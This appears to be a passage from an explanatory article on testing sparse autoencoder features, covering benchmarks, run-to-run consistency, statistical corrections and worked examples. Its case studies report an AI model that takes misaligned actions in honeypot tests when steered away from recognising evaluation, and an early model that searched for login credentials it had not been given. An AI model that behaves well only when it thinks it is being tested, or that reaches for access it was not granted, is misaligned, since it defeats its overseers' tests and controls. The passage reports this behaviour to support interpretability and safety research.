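The version's share exceeded 20 per cent in fewer than one in a thousand simulations of pure noise. It exceeded 20 per cent for only seven of the 34 scores. Four of these are basic measures, three of reconstruction error and one of how many latents ever fire. The other three are RAVEL and two scores from the larger sparse-probing test, one with one latent and one with five. The best version also depended on the score. One version was best on reconstruction in every run, while another was best on sparse probing with five latents.

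If a score fails to separate the four versions, it may be too insensitive, or the versions may recover the model's features equally well. We can't tell which without knowing the model's true features. When Chanin compared four SAEs that differed more in design and sparsity, the scores agreed much more about the ranking. The average correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the similar SAEs.

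As training continued and reconstruction improved in these four SAEs, TPP also fell in all of them when the test removed 50 latents or more, and SCR fell in two even at its usual setting. This trend is hard to defend in a measure of SAE quality. Karvonen and colleagues had reported that both scores rise with training, and had offered this as a check on the scores' validity. The two findings may be compatible, because most of the rise in the earlier study came in the first 20 million tokens of a run of about 200 million, while Chanin measured the trend from 100 million tokens to 1.5 billion. The scores may rise early in training, when latents first become useful, and fall later.

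Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The evidence supports this for comparisons between trained SAEs. Because the evidence comes mostly from one artificial model and one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it supports rejecting the scores that failed more strongly than it supports trusting those that passed.

### Games and sentences with known variables

Real networks trained on chess or Othello are a middle case between artificial data and ordinary text, because researchers know some of the relevant variables. The moves so far determine the position, so researchers can check a latent against exact facts, such as whether there is a knight on F3. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEs on such board states in 2024, in the same study that found much less structure in untrained chess networks.

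Board states are easier to check than concepts like harmfulness, because checking whether a knight is on F3 takes no judgment. But the network may represent the board using different variables from the ones researchers test. For example, it might represent whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the piece is black. A latent that matched this variable perfectly would match "black" only half the time if the two players' turns were equally common in the test. A low score could then mean either that the SAE had failed or that the researchers had chosen the wrong variables.

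Makelov, Lange and Nanda took a different approach in 2024, using a task in which GPT-2 has to choose between two names. As Chanin describes it, they built supervised dictionaries to stand in for the model's true features. A supervised dictionary gets its directions from labelled examples, with an entry for each attribute that researchers think the model uses, such as which name comes first. If the entries reconstruct the activations and control the answers well, that is evidence that the attributes workably describe what the model computes. An SAE that does much worse has missed something that a dictionary of directions could have captured.

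Such a dictionary is a standard of comparison, not a full list of true features. Another choice of attributes might work equally well. An SAE could also find a variable that nobody thought to label, and this would not improve its score. Both methods are therefore better at showing that an SAE has missed a variable than at showing that it has found one the model doesn't represent.

### Would another training run find the same features?

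If an SAE recovered all of a model's true features, retraining it from different random weights should recover them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random starting weights, shared about 30 per cent of their features. Features differed between runs across three language models and several SAE designs. They varied more for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity.

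TopK's 99.9 per cent recovery on artificial data would suggest the opposite, since two SAEs that each found nearly every true feature would have to agree. So either real activations suit TopK much less well than the artificial data did, or they don't have a single set of sparse features to find.

However, low overlap doesn't prove that the features are false. If a model had 437,000 true features and each SAE found a random 131,000 of them, two SAEs would share about 30 per cent of their features even though every latent was correct. The GPT-2 results described earlier suggest that SAEs don't sample features this evenly. About half the latents reappeared in almost every run and a tenth in almost none, whereas random sampling would make every latent reappear at a similar rate.

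A wrong L0 can also lead to wrong features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argued this in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), and a small calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose features A and B, at right angles and of strength 1, each occur alone in 15 per cent of inputs and together in another 15 per cent. An SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. With the true directions, it reconstructs half of each input that contains both, and the average squared error is 0.150. If the latent for A stays exact and the one for B tilts towards A by an angle *θ*, the tilted latent can handle the mixed inputs, and the error becomes

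0.15 sin²*θ* + 0.15(1 − sin 2*θ*)

This error is lowest, at 0.057, when *θ* is about 32 degrees, so a false dictionary has a lower error than the true one. The true dictionary would have no error if the SAE could use two latents at once. The tilted latent has a cosine similarity of 0.85 to B, so it counts as a match at the 0.8 threshold, even though its similarity to A is 0.53.

The example also shows one way that training runs can learn different latents. Tilting the latent for A instead would give exactly the same error, so which feature the SAE gets right depends on the random starting weights. But if A occurred alone more often than B, tilting B's latent would be the better solution, and most runs would probably learn the same wrong direction.

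Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research should prioritize consistency between runs. They propose a measure that works like MCC but compares two SAEs with each other instead of comparing one with the true features, so it needs no labels and works on any model. If two runs disagree, at least one of them has not found all the true features. If they agree, the result is reliable, but the features may still be wrong, because SAEs with the same training loss can share errors, as in the case where A is more common.

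### What this means for a single feature

In many cases no single dictionary is clearly the best, which makes disagreement between runs matter more than if training had simply failed to find the best one. A problem is called non-identifiable when more than one answer fits the data equally well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* points out that earlier mathematical work had shown that finding a sparse dictionary is non-identifiable unless the data meet fairly strong conditions.

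Suppose a "poodle" feature occurs only when a "dog" feature does. The activations are then either *d* (a dog of another breed) or *d* + *p* (a poodle). One dictionary has the entries *d* and *p*, and another has *d* and *d* + *p*. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly. The second is sparser because it needs only one entry for a poodle, but that doesn't mean its entries are the model's own features. The activations don't show whether the model stores "poodle" as an addition to "dog" or as a separate animal.

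Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) go further in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, arguing that SAEs do not arrive at a standard set of parts. Paulo and Belrose draw a similar conclusion from their overlap figures and recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

Much of what researchers say about one latent doesn't depend on having a list of the model's true features. The "harmful request" latent has the same precision and sensitivity on its test prompts whether or not another SAE would contain it. If ablating it stops the model from refusing, that result also holds, because both findings are measurements of this latent in this model.

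Claims about what the model contains are less secure. A latent for poodles doesn't show that the model has a separate unit for them, because the other dictionary describes the same activations without a poodle latent. We also can't count the model's concepts by counting latents. A missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks a concept, since another run might have produced one.

A researcher can be more confident in some entries than in the dictionary as a whole. Both dictionaries in the example contain the direction *d*, so it is better supported than *p* or *d* + *p*. But the latent for *d* fires on poodles in the first dictionary and not in the second, as in absorption. Latents from different runs can therefore share a direction and still fire on different inputs, even if that direction appears in every run.

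Researchers can sometimes use evidence from outside the layer to decide between the two. If later layers respond to *d* in the same way whether or not *p* is present, then the model uses "dog" as a variable for poodles too, and the latent that doesn't fire on poodles describes the model less well. Researchers can test this by removing *d* from the activations for poodles and for other dogs and comparing the effects. They can do this without knowing the rest of the dictionary, but they have to state in advance what the latent should do on poodles.

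## How is a claim about one feature tested from start to finish?

A complete test of a feature combines several measurements, with pass marks fixed in advance. The worked example below tests the "harmful request" latent this way. The data are invented, but the intervals and probabilities are calculated from them with standard formulas.

### Stating the claim and its rivals

Suppose researchers searched an SAE's 65,536 latents using the 10,000 prompts from the earlier example, and picked this latent because 95 of its 100 firings were on harmful requests. They claim that, on English prompts to this chat model, the latent fires when a user makes a harmful request and that its firing makes the model more likely to refuse.

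The researchers also need to say what would refute the claim. *Case Study*, an online checklist for judging SAE features, warns that checking a label against a feature's own firings is circular, because the label came from those firings. New prompts avoid this problem, so the researchers will drop the label if, on new prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends below 60 per cent for precision or 50 per cent for sensitivity. They will drop the claim about refusals if ablating the latent has no more effect than ablating similar latents. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes registering such predictions before generating the test data, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

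Two other labels could explain the same activations: "text about weapons" and "harmful request about weapons". To tell the three labels apart, the researchers write 50 prompts of each of four kinds and count how many activate the latent.

| Invented results | About weapons | About other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 44 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Harmless prompts | 8 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The harmless prompts about weapons, such as a question about how a museum should store old grenades, should be as similar as possible to the harmful ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* automates a similar step by finding sentences that resemble a latent's examples but do not activate it, and using them to reject labels that are too broad.

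The counts favour the label "harmful request about weapons". But the researchers used these prompts to choose the label, so they need new prompts to test it.

### Why selection and testing need separate data

A large enough search will find good-looking latents even if none of them means anything. Suppose that each of the 65,536 latents has a 50 per cent chance of firing on any text, whatever the text says, and that researchers compare them with labels on 40 texts. The chance that a given latent agrees with at least 32 labels is

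(1/2⁴⁰) × Σ C(40, *k*), for *k* from 32 to 40

or about 0.000091. Multiplied by 65,536, this gives about six latents with an accuracy of at least 80 per cent. On 40 new texts, these six would average 50 per cent, and the chance that any of them reaches 80 per cent again is about 1 in 1,800. Real latents fire less often and overlap with one another, so the exact number would differ.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) splits 1,200 text sequences into 60 per cent for training the SAE, 20 per cent for scoring its latents and 20 per cent for the final test. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use 7,063 prompts to select latents and a separate 1,755 to evaluate them. A split only helps if the parts differ in substance. If the same template produced prompts for both selection and evaluation, a latent that responds to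 the template will pass both.

### Precision and sensitivity on new prompts

To estimate precision, the researchers run the model on a large pool of new prompts and rank the latent's firings by strength. They sample 25 firings from each quarter of the ranking and mix those prompts with others that don't activate the latent. People who can't see the activations then label each prompt as harmful or harmless. In this invented case, 80 of the 100 firings are on harmful requests: 25 in the strongest quarter, then 23, 19 and 13 in the weaker ones.

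With *n* firings, of which a share *p* match the label, the Wilson method gives the 95 per cent interval as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. For 80 out of 100, the interval is about 71 to 87 per cent. With 320 out of 400 it would be 76 to 84 per cent, so halving its width takes about four times as many labels.

For the original 95 out of 100, the same formula gives an interval of 89 to 98 per cent, which doesn't overlap with the new one. The formula accounts only for random variation in which firings are sampled, not for the researchers having chosen this latent from 65,536 because it did well on those prompts.

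Sampling equally from each quarter works because each quarter contains the same number of firings. If the researchers had divided the range of activations into four equal bands, most firings might fall in the weakest one. Suppose the bands contained 2, 8, 20 and 70 per cent of firings, from strongest to weakest, and each band had the same results as the corresponding quarter. Weighting each band by its share of firings would give a precision of 61 per cent instead of 80.

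To measure sensitivity, people label another 4,000 prompts, chosen without looking at the latent. They find 200 harmful requests, 40 of them about weapons, and 60 harmless prompts about weapons. The table shows the results of applying all three labels to both samples.

| Label (invented results) | Precision | 95% interval | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 80 of 100 | 71–87% | 38 of 200 | 14–25% |
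| Text about weapons | 93 of 100 | 86–97% | 45 of 100 | 36–55% |
| Harmful request about weapons | 73 of 100 | 64–81% | 35 of 40 | 74–95% |

"Text about weapons" has the highest precision, so anyone who read only the text on which the latent fires would choose that label, but the latent misses more than half of all text about weapons. "Harmful request" fails on sensitivity. Only "harmful request about weapons" meets both conditions. Testing three labels raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the researchers might use stricter 98.3 per cent intervals. The lower limits for this label would then be 61 and 70 per cent, which are still high enough to pass.

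If one real prompt in a thousand is harmful, finding 200 harmful prompts would mean labelling about 200,000. A method that needs fewer labels is to label prompts that another classifier flags, plus a random sample of the rest, and weight each group by its share of the traffic.

### Null models and a second dictionary

The researchers next repeat the whole search, with the same splits, on an SAE trained on a random-weight version of the model and on a partly frozen SAE trained on the real model. Suppose the selected latents have F1 scores of 0.34 and 0.66, respectively, on the new prompts, compared with 0.80 for the original latent. Words such as "bomb" could account for the 0.34, so the original latent's higher score supports the claim that the model learned something beyond those words. The 0.66 shows that much of the match does not require a fully trained dictionary.

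They also train four more SAEs on the real model, from different random starting weights, and look for a latent with a similar direction that fires on most of the same prompts. Three of the four SAEs have one. The other SAE has one latent that fires on requests about firearms and another that fires on requests about explosives. Three out of four is compatible with a true rate from 30 to 95 per cent, so four SAEs are too few to show that the latent reappears reliably. The split into two latents in the other SAE is also a reason not to call the original latent a unit of the model itself.

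### Intervening at normal strength

To test whether the model uses the latent, the researchers ablate it on 200 new harmful requests about weapons that activate it. Refusals fall from 180 to 150, because 33 prompts stop producing a refusal and three start. The drop is 15 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 9.5 to 20.5. Ablating any one of ten control latents, matched on firing rate and average activation, changes the number of refusals by at most three.

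The researchers also add the latent's direction to the model's activations on 200 harmless prompts. At the latent's median strength, refusals rise from two to five, and at ten times that strength, they rise to 130. The first result shows that the latent by itself causes few additional refusals at a typical strength. Reporting only the second would hide this.

A latent's rank in the original search is a poor predictor of these results. Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that their search method ranked first for the task barely changed that probability. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, though the edit was only a quarter as large. They picked the example after their main analysis, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

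Their mathematical argument is more general. Ordinary prompts show how the output changes only along the directions in which the activations vary. If an edit moves the activations in another direction, the same observations are compatible with an effect of any size or sign. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed directions, partly because each group had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions. More prompts would cover more directions, though perhaps not the ones needed to predict the edit's effect.

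Researchers who have the model's weights can get a better forecast from the gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a small change in each activation:

predicted effect = average of (edit · gradient)

For an ablation, the edit is −*z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, Guo and colleagues found that when an ablation had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted its direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases. A linear probe did so in only 17 to 35 per cent, which is worse than guessing at random, probably in part because the probe was applied only to the last token and so predicted no change for latents that fired earlier. The gradient is still an approximation for small edits, so it can help choose which latents to ablate but can't replace the ablation.

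### Reporting what failed

The tests support a narrower claim than the original. On English prompts to this model, the latent fires on most harmful requests about weapons and on some harmless text about weapons, and it contributes to refusals. The report should also include the failed label, the size of the search, the weak effect of adding the latent at normal strength, and the SAE in which the latent did not reappear. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the claim passed several tests or researchers fitted it to the data afterwards.

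It helps to have fixed terms for how thoroughly a feature has been tested. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), which applies SAEs to a physics model, calls a latent a "candidate" when it correlates with a concept, "validated" after it passes tests on separate data and against matched controls, and "causal" only after it also passes intervention tests. By these standards, the latent in the example is causal for "harmful request about weapons" but only a candidate for "harmful request".

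### Testing many latents at once

Researchers often test hundreds of latents and keep those that pass. A common rule is to accept a result if its p-value, the chance of a result at least as strong when there is no real effect, is below 0.05. If 65,536 latents with no effect were tested this way, about 3,277 would pass.

False-discovery control limits the share of mistakes among the accepted latents. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the *K* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

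*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ *αk*/*K*

The correction accepts the *k* latents with the lowest p-values, and on average no more than a share *α* of those accepted are mistakes. For example, with 1,000 candidates and an *α* of 0.1, 50 latents pass if all have p-values of 0.005 or less. About five latents with no effect would reach that level by chance. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applies this correction to ablations of latents that each respond to one vocabulary item.

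The standard guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction, which may not hold for latents that compete to represent the same input. It also assumes a sample size fixed in advance. If researchers look at the data ten times as it comes in and stop at the first p-value below 0.05, their chance of a false positive rises from 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the same problem for interventions that researchers monitor or adapt as they go.

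*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, which Khera presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a method that avoids both assumptions. The method tests whether a latent is necessary for a behaviour, using pairs of runs with and without an intervention. Each latent gets an e-value, which works like the winnings from a series of fair bets, instead of a p-value.

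In a simple version, a latent's e-value starts at 1. For each prompt, researchers ablate the latent and, separately, a matched control. If ablating the latent lowers the chance of refusal more, they multiply the e-value by 1.5, and otherwise by 0.5. If the latent matters no more than the control, the e-value is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Researchers can therefore check the e-value after every prompt and stop at any point. If ablating the latent lowers the chance of refusal more on 16 of the first 20 prompts, the e-value is 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 41.

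When there are *K* candidates, a procedure called e-BH accepts the *k* latents with the highest e-values, using the largest *k* for which all of them reach

*K*/(*αk*)

This works regardless of how the latents depend on one another. With 89 candidates and an *α* of 0.05, accepting just one latent would require an e-value of 1,780, while accepting six would require about 297 for each. The 16 wins that were enough for one latent tested alone are far from enough here.

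In ten runs on an artificial task with known answers, Khera's procedure made no false discoveries and detected features more often when their causal effects were larger. On GPT-2 small, it tested 89 candidate latents on the task of choosing between two names and accepted six. Five of these already had published interpretations that fit the task. The other 83 may still affect the task in ways the test missed.

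Khera compared the results with those from Model-X knockoffs, which selected none of the latents on the same data. This method gives each latent an artificial copy that has the same statistical relationship to the other latents but no link of its own to the behaviour. A latent passes if it predicts the behaviour clearly better than its copy. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, had used knockoffs on 512 latents from Pythia-70M and accepted 129 as informative about sentiment, with a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries.

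The comparison may be less damaging to knockoffs than it looks. The version that Enkhbayar used, knockoff+, chooses a cutoff *t* such that

(1 + number of scores at or below −*t*) / (number of scores at or above *t*) ≤ *α*

The numerator is at least 1, so with an *α* of 0.05 the method accepts either no latents or at least 20. If Khera used this version at the same level, the method could not have returned only the six latents. Knockoffs also test whether a latent adds information about a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the latent.

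### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. Their best-known latent activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. They had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well text at different activation strengths matched the label "Golden Gate Bridge", and the text with the strongest activations matched best. When they held the latent at a very high value, Sonnet mentioned the bridge in its answers and described itself as the bridge.

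The label is unusually easy to test because a person can tell at a glance whether a passage mentions the bridge, and it is easy to write texts that test the obvious alternatives, such as "suspension bridges" or "San Francisco landmarks". The ratings support the claim that when the feature fires strongly, the text is nearly always about the bridge. The steering results support the claim that the direction is sufficient to make the model write about the bridge.

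The steering doesn't show what the latent does at its typical activation. *Case Study* notes that demonstrations of this kind use five to ten times that activation and seldom measure what else changes. It places the strongest SAE features, those that steer and reappear in retrained SAEs, near the level it calls "causally suggestive", and most others at "proposed", its lowest. These grades are for SAE features as a class, so they don't determine the grade of any one latent. To show that Claude 3 Sonnet used this latent when it wrote about the bridge, researchers would have needed to ablate it on ordinary prompts and compare the result with controls.

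### "Fake or suspicious content" in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a search for internal signs of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. AI developers test whether a model will misbehave by putting it in invented situations, known as honeypots, where it has an opportunity to do so. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, the results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

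Its researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer and compared its latents' activations in an early version of the model and the final one. On honeypot prompts, the latent whose activation had grown most was the one they labelled "Fake or suspicious content". It fires strongly on false statements and made-up terms, and promotes words like "fake" and "fraud".

They then steered against this latent, nine other SAE latents and four directions taken from pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one. Without steering, the model took no misaligned actions on 100 honeypot prompts, and on more than 80 of them it said that it was being tested. Steering against each of the 14 directions made the model say this less often, and for some directions it also increased the rate of misaligned actions, to at most 8 to 9 per cent. Steering against ten random SAE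 latents at the same strength produced no misaligned actions.

The random controls are the strongest evidence, because they show that steering equally hard in just any direction does not cause misbehaviour. The maximum, nine out of 100, is less certain. Its interval is 5 to 16 per cent, and it is the highest of 14 results, so a repeat with the same direction would probably give a lower figure. If steering were equally likely to change an action for better or worse, nine changes all for the worse would have a two-sided p-value of 0.004, or about 0.055 after multiplying by 14 to correct for the number of results. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by trial and error to get visible effects without garbled text.

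The effect depended on the test. Misaligned actions rose to only a few per cent on 50 prompts about sabotaging research and stayed at zero on an evaluation about financial crimes. In 50 automated audits, steering against "Fake or suspicious content" was one of two interventions that increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The model mostly complied with harmful instructions rather than pursuing its own aims.

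Anthropic also checked whether the latents predict behaviour without steering. The researchers sampled ten responses to each of the 100 honeypot prompts from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of four latents, including this one, predicted whether the behaviour was misaligned only weakly, though better than chance. This is some evidence that the latents matter when the model isn't steered, but the correlation could also arise because some prompts are both less convincing and less tempting.

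The evidence supports the claim that reducing certain directions, including some related to fakeness, can make this model behave worse on some tests. It doesn't show that the "Fake or suspicious content" latent represents the model's awareness of being evaluated. Honeypots contain invented companies and emails, so a latent for fake-looking text would fire on them whether or not the model concluded that it was being tested. Researchers could separate these explanations by using real messages that contain obvious falsehoods and realistic tests that contain nothing fake. Anthropic also raises the possibility that its directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but considers this less likely because neither the prompt pairs nor the latents' examples refer to good or bad conduct. Steering at every token also changes activations where the latent is inactive, so it tests the latent's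 normal role less directly than ablation does.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a reason to test more than one steering strength. In one episode, an early version of the model searched for login credentials it had not been given, and a latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Amplifying the latent reduced the search because the model more often refused and called the task unsafe. Steering against the latent also reduced the search, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad action and stronger amplification suppressed it. An experiment at a single strength could therefore have suggested that the latent promotes the behaviour in its label or that it suppresses it, depending on the strength chosen.

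Anthropic suggests that such latents represent both the action and a negative judgement of it. The card also reports that positive emotion vectors, which Anthropic derives from stories about characters' feelings, make destructive actions more likely. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) identifies two hypotheses that fit the card's published evidence, and notes that Anthropic doesn't report the emotion vectors and SAE latents together for the most important episodes. Reporting both for the same episodes would be a first step towards telling the hypotheses apart.

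### The least evidence each claim needs

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. Observations support only claims about association, so a claim about what an intervention would do needs other evidence. In the table, X is a concept and Y is a behaviour, and every row assumes the data were not used to choose the feature or its label.

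| Claim | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| When it fires, X is usually present | Precision, with an interval, on firings from the whole activation range |
| It fires only on X | The same, with a lower limit near 100%, plus close non-examples of X |
| It fires on all X | Sensitivity on varied examples of X, chosen without using the feature |
| It responds to X, not to something that accompanies X | Texts that contain one without the other |
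| The model learned X in training | A better score than the same search gives on a random-weight network |
| Training the SAE was needed to find X | A better score than the same search gives with a partly frozen SAE |
| It is the model's own unit for X | Recurrence in retrained SAEs, and evidence that later layers treat it as one variable; even both may not settle it |
| Its direction can produce Y | Steering at several strengths, compared with matched controls |
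| The model uses it for Y | Ablation or patching at normal activations, compared with matched controls |
| It will detect X in real use | Precision and sensitivity on real traffic, with X as rare as it is there |
| A search found many features that affect Y | An intervention on each, with control of false discoveries |
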